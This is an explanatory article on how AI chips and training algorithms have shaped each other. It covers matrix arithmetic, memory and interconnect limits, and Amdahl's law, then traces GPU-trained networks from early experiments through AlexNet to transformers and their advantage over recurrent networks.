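# How hardware and algorithms drive each other in AI, and how parallel computing makes large clusters useful

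## What do AI chips compute, and why does working in parallel matter?

Modern artificial intelligence is built on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train a network by running it on examples and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Training the largest models takes so much arithmetic that developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips. Chips and algorithms have shaped each other, though accounts of AI progress usually list improvements in them as separate causes. Researchers have favoured methods that run well on the chips they can get, and chip designers have built for the methods that researchers use.

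Parallelism, which means dividing a calculation into parts that run at the same time, ties AI hardware and algorithms together. An accelerator is any chip built or used for AI arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend. A cluster is a group of accelerators on a fast network that can work on one job. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that the five biggest designers of AI chips had together delivered about 20 million by the last quarter of 2025, and that a single leading AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands.

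### Training as matrix multiplication

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a row of numbers. A layer of the model multiplies those rows by a grid of weights. Here is a tiny case with two tokens, two numbers per token and four weights:

```
  tokens      weights      output
| 1   2 |    | 5   6 |    | 19   22 |
| 3   4 | ×  | 7   8 | =  | 43   50 |
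```

The 19 is 1×5 + 2×7, from the first row of the tokens and the first column of the weights. The 22 is 1×6 + 2×8, from the same row and the second column. No entry of the output depends on another, so four workers could compute all four at the same time. In a real model, a layer might multiply 1,024 tokens, each with 8,192 numbers, by an 8,192 × 8,192 grid of weights. That product has about 8.4 million entries, which are also independent of each other.

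This work is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). Multiplying a B × D grid by a D × F grid takes about 2BDF FLOP, because each of the BF entries in the result needs D multiplications and almost as many additions. The realistic layer above therefore takes about 140 billion FLOP. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which Jacob Austin and colleagues wrote at Google DeepMind in 2025, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

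Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text layer by layer and makes predictions. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The update then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives this rule of thumb from the common types of layer. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute, because most layers need one product to get the gradients of their own weights and another to carry the error back to the previous layer. The update happens only once per batch, as Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis of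 that ratio, so it takes the same amount of compute however much text the batch holds.

The cycle also contains serial dependencies, meaning that some steps cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. For example, the tenth layer takes the output of the ninth as its input, and each batch uses the weights as updated after the previous batch. A large amount of the work within each layer can be done in parallel, but the layers and the updates must run in order.

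### CPUs and GPUs

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, suits programs in which each instruction may depend on the last. Its designers devote much of the chip to caches, which keep recently used data nearby, and to circuits that manage the order of instructions. A GPU devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic, according to NVIDIA's programming guide. It runs thousands of threads, or streams of instructions, at once. Each thread is slower than a CPU's, but the total output is far higher.

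This design comes from computer graphics. David Black-Schaffer's lecture slides on GPU architecture start with a frame of 2.3 million pixels, each of which the chip can calculate independently. Each pixel can take a long time as long as the chip works on many at once. It is also much easier to put four times as many simple processors on a chip than to make one processor four times as fast. A chip can calculate the entries of a matrix product independently too, which is why one made for video games could train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention in 2012.

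GPUs have since become more specialised. In 2017 NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, added circuits called Tensor Cores. The earliest version multiplied two 4 × 4 grids and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps in a single tick of the chip's clock (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The specialisation has drawbacks. The same paper finds that NVIDIA's top GPU of 2025 draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as the leading server-class CPUs and costs almost five times as much. CPUs also remain the better choice for some work. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) puts the peak arithmetic speed of CPUs at about a tenth that of accelerators, but finds CPUs much better at problems where fetching data is the bottleneck, such as large recommendation systems.

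### Arithmetic, memory bandwidth and interconnect

A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic circuits. Most of a model's weights are stored in memory chips beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the two. Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so they also need an interconnect, the links that carry data between accelerators. For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, while NVIDIA's widely used H100 from 2022 came with 80 GB of memory.

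An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers but moves only 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from memory, so it must do roughly 300 FLOP for every byte it moves or its arithmetic circuits will be partly idle. How To Scale Your Model checks whether a calculation does enough arithmetic by comparing the time the arithmetic takes with the time the data movement takes. The longer of the two approximates the total time, since they can usually overlap. For the layer with 1,024 tokens, the arithmetic takes about 140 microseconds and the memory traffic about 50, so the chip stays busy. With a single token, the arithmetic takes only about 0.14 microseconds, but the chip must still load every weight, which takes 40 microseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Training on large batches avoids this because the chip processes many tokens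 together and uses each weight many times per load.

Links between chips are even slower. NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs in the same server or rack, provides 900 GB/s per H100, counting both directions, so the chip can do about 1,100 FLOP in the time it takes to exchange one byte with a neighbour. Beyond the rack, bandwidth drops by roughly another factor of ten, according to *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026). NVIDIA has responded by increasing the number of GPUs in each NVLink group from 8 to 72.

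Arithmetic speed has improved faster than either kind of data movement. NVLink bandwidth tripled from 600 GB/s on NVIDIA's A100 (2020) to 1,800 GB/s on its B200 (2024), according to a table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Even so, *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory design, reports that the ratio of arithmetic speed to interconnect bandwidth rose about 2.5 times from the A100 to the GB300, a later chip than the B200.

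The gap is much larger over a longer period. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted trends to the best NVIDIA datacentre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found annual growth of 68.7% in 16-bit arithmetic and 29.6% in memory bandwidth. A decade at those rates multiplies arithmetic by about 187 and bandwidth by about 13. Gholami and colleagues put the gains in server hardware over about 20 years at 60,000-fold for arithmetic, 100-fold for memory bandwidth and 30-fold for interconnect. Engineers call the resulting bottleneck the memory wall, a name William Wulf and Sally McKee coined in 1995.

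Some of this divergence comes from the switch to shorter numbers. GPUs had no 16-bit arithmetic circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier chips, and the move to 16 bits and Tensor Cores alone brought roughly a tenfold jump. Shorter numbers also take fewer bytes to move, which comparing FLOP/s with bytes per second doesn't account for. But even at a fixed 32-bit precision, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubled only every four. AI formats have already shrunk to 8 or 4 bits, so the jump from shorter numbers will be hard to repeat, and the gap may widen more slowly than in the 2010s.

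### From chips to training compute

Training compute is the total FLOP spent on training one model. Seen from the hardware, it is a product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful model calculations. It falls when chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, or when faults interrupt the work. Epoch AI gave a range of 20% to 70% for training runs. Austin and colleagues warn in the introduction to *How to Scale Your Model* that a carelessly programmed chip can easily run at a tenth of its rated speed.

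Seen from the model, the same quantity is about 6 × parameters × tokens, the two FLOP of the forward pass plus the four of the backward pass. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, sets the two expressions equal, which makes it possible to estimate how long a run will take. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

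Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s and reaches 40% utilisation. The cluster then delivers 10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second, and the run takes a little over 18 days. At 20% utilisation, the run takes 37 days on the same chips. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would take about 500 years.

No foreseeable improvement in a single chip would close a gap of that size, so developers have relied heavily on adding chips. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips. However, the factors in the hardware formula affect one another. Adding chips increases the data they must exchange, and utilisation tends to fall as the cluster grows.

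### Amdahl's law and larger models

How much can extra chips help if some of the work cannot be divided? Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the classic argument in 1967. Let p be the share of the one-chip running time that can run in parallel, and N the number of chips:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If a job takes 100 hours on one chip and all but one hour of the work can be divided among chips, 1,000 chips can do the divisible part in about six minutes. The rest still takes an hour, so the whole job takes 1.1 hours, a speedup of 91. With 10,000 chips the speedup is only 99, and no number of chips could raise it above 100. At the scale of current clusters, 100,000 chips can work at half their combined capacity only if no more than about one part in 100,000 of the work cannot be divided.

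Many computer scientists once took this as proof that machines with very many processors were pointless. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, challenged this view with results from Sandia National Laboratories, where a team had run three physics simulations on 1,024 processors. With serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%, Amdahl's formula predicts speedups between about 110 and 200, but the team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson argued that the formula holds the size of the job fixed, whereas people with a bigger machine normally run a bigger problem. As the problem grew, loading and starting the program took about as long as before, while the divisible part of the simulation grew almost in proportion to the number of processors.

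The 100-hour job behaves the same way if its parallel part grows and its serial hour does not:

| Parallel work (hours on one chip) | Serial work (hours) | Time on 1,000 chips (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 1.1 | 91 |
| 990 | 1 | 2.0 | 498 |
| 9,900 | 1 | 10.9 | 908 |

Amdahl's formula still gives every speedup in the table, because the serial share falls from 1% to about 0.01%. Gustafson's own formula, N + (1 − N)s′, gives a larger speedup for the same percentage because s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, whereas Amdahl's formula uses the share on one processor. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives the example of a run on ten processors that spends 60% of its time on serial work. With 60%, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.6 and Gustafson's gives 4.6. On one processor, the same serial work would take only 13% of the total time,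 and with 13% Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6.

Larger neural networks have much the same effect. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the weights and the arithmetic per token, while the number of layers that must run in order stays the same. Wider layers also need less communication between chips relative to arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of two TPUs that multiply two matrices together, each handling half of the inner dimension D, the length of the rows and columns being multiplied. The chips must then exchange partial sums. The amount of data they exchange does not depend on D, but the arithmetic grows with it. On these chips, communication takes longer than arithmetic until D reaches about 8,755. Both chips would be idle much of the time if D were 4,096, but would stay busy if it were 16,384.

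A larger training run eases Amdahl's limit only to the extent that the added work can run in parallel. A deeper model adds layers that must run in sequence. Training on more text requires either more updates, which are also sequential, or more text in each batch, which helps only up to a point. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a 1988 technical report, scaled-up problems escape Amdahl's limit when each processor exchanges data only with its immediate neighbours. Training only partly meets that condition, because chips working on different portions of a batch must combine their gradients before every update. How much this slows training depends on how engineers divide the run.

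A bigger problem also takes longer, even when it keeps the chips busy. In a Google DeepMind keynote at the Hot Chips conference, Shazeer (2025) treated training compute as quadratic in the number of parameters, because a larger model does more arithmetic on each token and also needs more training tokens. By that rule, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much arithmetic to train, so on ten times as many chips at the same utilisation, the run lasts ten times as long.

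## How did graphics chips change which algorithms succeeded?

AlexNet was trained with backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass, which was already decades old. Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) traces it to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. In 1989 researchers used it to train a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image so that the same few weights can detect an edge or a texture anywhere. Backpropagation worked on small problems such as reading digits, but on larger ones training took weeks or months, and gradients tended to shrink towards zero as they passed back through many layers. By the 2000s, much of the research on digit recognition had moved to support vector machines, which classify a new example by comparing it with selected training examples.

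### The first neural networks on GPUs

Until 2007, anyone who wanted to train a neural network on a GPU had to rewrite the calculation as a series of drawing operations. A few groups did this from 2004 and got modest speedups. NVIDIA then released CUDA, a programming language similar to C, which made GPUs much easier to use for work other than graphics.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng wanted to train deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time, with 100 million weights (*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, 2009). Published examples had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. A cluster of ordinary computers was little help because each update depended on the one before. Instead, the team divided the work inside each update among thousands of GPU threads, some of which handled a single number. When they multiplied two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices on the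 GPU, copying data to and from it took 99.5% of the time and the arithmetic took the rest, so they kept all the weights in the GPU's own memory throughout training.

They compared an NVIDIA GTX 280, a gaming card, with a dual-core CPU running a well-optimised mathematics library:

| Weights (millions) | CPU, seconds per million examples | GPU, seconds per million examples | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
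| 0.6 | 497 | 39 | 12.9 |
| 4.2 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 |
| 36.9 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 |
| 45.1 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 |

A GPU cut the time to train a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. Raina and colleagues attribute the higher speedups to the GPU's efficiency on large matrices, but the CPU's slowdown seems to have mattered more. From the second row of their timings to the last, the number of weights rose 11-fold, while the GPU's time rose 9-fold and the CPU's 42-fold.

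The following year, Intel engineers challenged speedups of this size in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010). They ran 14 tasks on the same model of card and on a newer quad-core Intel CPU, after tuning the code for both. The GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average, 3.9 times faster at matrix multiplication and 2.8 times faster at convolution. Intel sells CPUs and so had an interest in the result, but the comparison favoured the GPU by leaving out the time taken to copy data to the card. Much of the reported 70-fold advantage therefore probably reflected the particular CPU and its software. The practical gain for a researcher in 2009 was still large, since a cheap gaming card cut weeks of computing to a day.

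Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), at the Swiss institute IDSIA, used that gain to test whether deep networks had failed for lack of computing time. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they trained plain networks, without convolution or any of the newer training tricks, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A GTX 280 ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than their CPU. Their best network had 12 million weights, trained for 114.5 hours and misclassified 35 of 10,000 test digits. At CPU speed, the same run would have taken about half a year. The previous best methods were more complex and misclassified 39 or 40, so the improvement was small, but the result showed that an old algorithm could match them given enough computation. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms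 and software".

However, their own experiment also depended on a software technique that distorted every training digit differently on each pass through the data, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Without these new examples, a network with 12 million weights could easily have memorised the 60,000 training digits.

The group then moved to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three image benchmarks, including an error rate of 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Later that year, an ensemble of the group's GPU networks beat human accuracy in a traffic-sign contest, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by group member Jürgen Schmidhuber. GPU-trained networks were winning contests a year before AlexNet,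 but on smaller sets of images.

### AlexNet

ImageNet was a much harder test. Its creators collected over 15 million photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. A program's top-5 error was the share of test images whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights in eight layers that trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. Each card had 3 GB of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the filters on each. The cards exchanged data only at certain layers. For example, filters in the third layer took input from both cards, while those in the fourth and fifth took input only from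 their own. The split network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower than a one-card network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, and it trained slightly faster.

The memory limit therefore changed the network's design as well as how the team ran it. In every run, the filters on one card came to respond mostly to colour, and those on the other mostly to patterns without colour.

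The team's entry won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the full collection of 15 million images. A single network had an error of 18.2%, which would still have beaten the runner-up by 8 points.

OpenAI, in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, estimated the training compute of one such network in two ways. The first starts from the chips and assumes 33% utilisation:

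2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × (5.5 × 86,400) seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The second counts the operations in the model. Each image needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps in the forward pass. The factor of 2 converts steps to FLOP, and the factor of 3 includes the backward pass:

1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's published figure for the second method is 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The inputs it printed give a different result, probably because it rounded them. The close match supports the assumed utilisation, though the inputs are uncertain. Dive into Deep Learning's chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* uses a rounder figure of a billion steps per image and gets 6.5 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three.

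Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 13 million times as much compute as training AlexNet. In theory, one H100 at 40% utilisation could do AlexNet's training arithmetic in about 20 minutes. According to Dive into Deep Learning, a quad-core CPU from AlexNet's time had about an eighth of the peak speed of one GTX 580. At equal utilisation, that CPU would have needed about three months.

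### What data and algorithms contributed

GPU speed would not have been enough with the older methods. Earlier networks usually passed each neuron's output through a curve such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, so the gradient there is close to zero and learning is slow. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, x) and has a constant slope for every positive input. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error in a sixth of the iterations that tanh needed. The factor varies between networks, but if it held for AlexNet, training with tanh would have taken about a month instead of five or six days. ReLUs may thus have saved nearly as much time as replacing a CPU with a GPU.

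Other techniques dealt with overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. Dropout sets each neuron's output to zero with a probability of one half during training, so that no neuron can rely on particular others. Krizhevsky and colleagues found substantial overfitting without it. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training iterations, but a fast chip made this practical. The team also enlarged the dataset by training on random crops and mirror images. The CPU prepared these while the GPU worked on the previous batch, so they added no training time. Without this extra data, overfitting would have forced the team to use a much smaller network.

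The photographs were a separate contribution. Most earlier labelled collections held tens of thousands of images, and the network, with 60 million weights, overfitted even with 1.2 million images. The paper doesn't report how ReLU or dropout changed the final error rate. Its other measurements come from removing one feature at a time from a nearly complete design, so they can't be added up into shares for hardware, data and algorithms. The three depended on each other. More data called for a larger network, which needed a faster chip, and the chip's speed was of little use if the network overfitted.

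### Did GPUs choose the winner?

Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a design for a programmable computer. Babbage never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough, and others rediscovered its main ideas a century later.

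Hooker's main example is the decades between the invention of backpropagation and its success. CPUs handled the matrix multiplications of neural networks badly, and most of the parallel machines of the 1980s and early 1990s, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, were better suited to logic programming. The languages that AI students learned, LISP and Prolog, also suited systems of hand-written logical rules, and Hooker argues that this helped such systems stay popular. Some groups built chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market they could not pay for repeated redesigns. GPUs had a consumer market because people bought them for video games.

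This is a strong case in one respect, because the later success of neural networks proves that the neglected idea was good. It is weaker on what caused the delay. Hooker writes that training networks with multiple layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible", but researchers had already trained small convolutional networks on them. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012), Ranzato, Monga and colleagues at Google used 16,000 CPU cores for three days to train a network with a billion connections. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), by Coates and colleagues, describes the alternative of "scaling up" with GPUs, and Hooker cites it as solving the same task with a tiny fraction of the processors. CPUs could train large networks, but few laboratories could afford enough of them.

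By a rough calculation, a better-suited chip would have shortened the wait between 1989 and 2012 by years, but probably not by decades. Cireşan and colleagues put the growth in computing power per euro at 100 to 1,000 times per decade. At that rate, a tenfold advantage for GPUs over CPUs equals three to five years of general progress. The delay without GPUs could have been longer, since single CPU cores had nearly stopped getting faster by 2009. But at the same rate, AlexNet's computing power would have cost between 10,000 and a million times as much in 1992. Most of the wait therefore came from computers of every kind being too slow, and from the lack of large labelled datasets.

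GPUs also sped up support vector machines, a rival to neural networks. *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* (Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer, 2008) describes a GPU program that trained them 9 to 35 times faster than a standard CPU program. Early GPU speedups for neural networks were of the same order, which suggests that GPUs were not the reason neural networks beat equally good rivals.

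The two methods benefit differently from extra speed. A support vector machine of this kind has to keep many of its training examples and compare new inputs with them. On the largest dataset in the study, it kept about 270,000 of 561,000 examples. A neural network has a fixed number of weights, so classifying an image takes the same work however many images it trained on. That made networks a better match for a dataset the size of ImageNet. This comparison applies only indirectly to the 2012 ImageNet competition, because the runner-up used a different approach, with classifiers trained on hand-designed image features.

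GPUs seem to have revealed the strength of neural networks in 2012 more than they created it. The networks kept improving as they grew, and removing even one convolutional layer lowered AlexNet's accuracy. But nobody put the same effort and hardware into the rival methods, and Hooker acknowledges that it's hard to model how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

The lottery argument may apply better to ideas that came after the GPU's success. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to make image recognition less sensitive to rotation. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. This is a handicap, but no one knows whether capsule networks would have done better on other chips. Yazdanbakhsh (2025) argues in *Beyond Moore's Law* that the lottery speeds up research on methods that fit current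 chips, as with AlexNet, and can hold back those that don't.

### From two GPUs to hundreds

After AlexNet, training compute grew much faster than the chips themselves improved. OpenAI's analysis covered 15 well-known systems and found that the compute behind the largest results had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly tenfold a year. It divided the history into four eras:

| Period | Hardware behind large results | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
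|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | GPUs uncommon in machine learning | |
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 GPUs, each rated at 1–2 trillion FLOP/s | 0.001–0.1 |
| 2014–2016 | 10–100 GPUs, each rated at 5–10 trillion FLOP/s | 0.1–10 |
| 2016–2017 | TPUs, faster interconnects and more parallel algorithms | up to about 1,700 |

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training AlexNet took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Training the largest system, AlphaGo Zero, took 300,000 times as much. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

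Faster chips contributed to the growth in compute, but OpenAI concluded that it came primarily from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. In one of its examples, the 2017-era project Neural Architecture Search ran 800 GPUs for 28 days. Compared with AlexNet, it used 400 times as many chips for 5.1 times as long, and each chip was 2.7 times as fast, so it used about 5,400 times the compute. That increase equals 12.4 doublings, and the extra chips account for 8.6 of them.

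OpenAI measured the compute used to train a single model because it thought this figure was most likely to track how powerful the best models were. This figure differed from the total compute a company owned because limits on parallelism restricted how large a model could be and how much it could usefully be trained. Between 2014 and 2016, for instance, splitting each batch among more GPUs brought diminishing returns, a limit that depends on batch size. If a company in 2015 had 10,000 GPUs but could use only 100 of them efficiently on one model, it could help its research by running 100 experiments at once, but it could not train one model with 100 times the compute.

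The Neural Architecture Search project trained 12,800 separate small networks in search of a good design, so its GPUs didn't have to share the work of training one network. OpenAI counted the combined compute of all these runs as one result. Growth in its chart therefore reflects both better ways of dividing one training run and methods that produce many independent runs.

Important ideas could also come from small experiments. OpenAI lists the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as using 0.089 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 15 times as much as AlexNet but a tiny fraction of what AlphaGo Zero used.

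*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found slower growth than OpenAI had. Across 123 systems, training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months between 2010 and 2022. The paper also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute started about 100 to 1,000 times above the older trend and doubled about every 10 months. OpenAI had fitted one line through ordinary systems from the early years and very large ones from the later years, which made growth look steeper than it was within either group.

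Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that the two groups are distinct, and the slower figure for large models is based on fewer than 20 systems. But even if training compute doubled only every 10 months, it grew much faster than GPU speed at 32-bit precision, which took 2.3 years to double. So although OpenAI overestimated the rate of growth, faster chips still cannot explain most of the growth.

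## Why did transformers displace recurrent networks, and what did they give up?

Convolutional networks suited GPUs because a chip can process every part of a photograph at the same time. Language was harder to divide up. Until 2017, most systems that translated or generated text used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The best-known kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which drops recurrence and processes all positions of a training sequence at once.

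### One training sequence through both networks

Suppose a training text is 1,000 tokens long. In one common form of LSTM, the memory is a row of numbers, and each token changes every number in it as follows:

new memory = f × old memory + (1 − f) × z

Here z is the new content, and f, the forget gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory is kept. The network calculates f and z from the current token and its own output at the previous token, so it can't calculate them for token 500 until it has finished token 499. It can do some of the arithmetic ahead of time, such as multiplying all the tokens by the weights that apply only to the input, but the memory updates still form a chain of 1,000 steps. The backward pass goes through the same chain in reverse. In a stack of six layers, the second layer can start on token 1 as soon as the first layer finishes it, so the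 whole stack takes about 1,005 steps.

A transformer layer has no such chain. It turns each token into three rows of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then compares every query with every key, in a calculation called attention:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V are grids that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the length of each query. The product QKᵀ (with K turned on its side) is a 1,000 × 1,000 grid of scores, one for each pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the values. A GPU can do the work within each multiplication in parallel. The rest of the layer processes each position separately. Six layers must still run in order, but the number of steps is the same for 1,000 tokens as for ten.

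A language model must learn to predict each token without seeing it. The designers therefore set the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions zero weight. The network can then make a prediction at each of the 1,000 positions in one pass, using only the text up to that point.

The available software also influenced the formula. An older kind of attention compared queries and keys with a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues considered the two kinds similar in theoretical complexity, but the version above was much faster in practice because it could use highly optimised matrix multiplication code.

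"Attention Is All You Need" compares types of layer by total work, the number of steps that must run in order, and the longest path a signal must travel between two positions. In the table, n is the number of tokens, d is how many numbers represent each token, and k is the width of a convolution. The formulas leave out constant factors. The last column gives the total work for n = 1,000 and d = 512, the value used in the smaller of the paper's two transformers.

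| Layer | Total work | Steps in order | Longest path | Work at n = 1,000, d = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²d | constant | constant | 512 million |
| Recurrent | nd² | n | n | 262 million |
| Convolutional | knd² | constant | logₖ n | 786 million (k = 3) |

For this sequence, attention does about twice as much work as recurrence, not counting the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values, which grow with nd². The transformer could still be faster because the GPU had plenty of spare arithmetic capacity that the LSTM couldn't use. Attention does less work than recurrence when a sequence is shorter than the width of the network, as sentences in translation usually were. At 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, it does about 12 times as much.

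An LSTM can still keep a GPU busy by processing many sequences in parallel. An H100 can perform about 300 FLOP for each byte it reads from memory, so if it reloads the weights at every step, it needs roughly 300 sequences at once, or 300,000 tokens if each sequence has 1,000. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that longer sequences also take up more memory, so fewer of them fit in a batch. A transformer can keep the chip busy with a single 1,000-token sequence because it applies the weights to all the tokens at once.

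The difference is larger on a cluster. A batch of 4 million tokens contains 4,000 such sequences. If every chip ran the whole LSTM, they would keep only about 13 chips fully busy.

### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on English-to-German translation, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for training, and on English-to-French, with 36 million. They trained the smaller model for 12 hours and the larger one for 3.5 days, on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with human translations. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained networks.

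| System | Type | German BLEU | German training FLOP | French BLEU | French training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | LSTM | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | LSTM | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | Convolutional | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, small | Attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
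| Transformer, large | Attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The small transformer beat the GNMT ensemble on German with less than a fiftieth of the training compute. On French, it did worse than a single GNMT model, and the large transformer scored highest.

Like OpenAI's first estimate for AlexNet, these FLOP figures start from the chips, but they make no allowance for utilisation. For the large transformer:

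8 GPUs × 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s × (3.5 × 86,400) seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

OpenAI's later estimate for the transformer is a third of this figure, which fits OpenAI's usual assumption of 33% utilisation. Because the higher figure counts idle time as work, the same method would make an LSTM that used its GPUs badly appear to need more computation than it actually performed. The method fairly compares what developers had to pay for, but it doesn't show how much of the transformer's advantage came from using the chips better and how much came from learning more per operation.

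The convolutional system, ConvS2S, also processed all positions in parallel, and on German it beat the LSTM with less than half the compute. The small transformer beat ConvS2S by two points with about a third of its compute, so parallelism probably wasn't the transformer's only advantage. Attention also connects any two words directly, whereas in an LSTM a signal from the first of 1,000 tokens has to persist through 999 memory updates to reach the last. Vaswani and colleagues expected shorter paths to make long-range connections easier to learn. Translation scores for a few systems can't show that transformers generally need less compute than LSTMs, but later experiments measured the difference directly.

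### Generation is still one token at a time

A transformer can train on all positions in a text at once only because the whole text is already available. When it generates text, each new token becomes part of the input for the next. It can process a 1,000-token prompt in one pass, but generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, one after another.

A transformer normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token and uses them all at each step, so its memory use and work per token grow with the length of the text. In a recurrent network such as an LSTM, both stay constant. This efficiency is a large part of why researchers returned to recurrence, but they needed a version that could also train in parallel.

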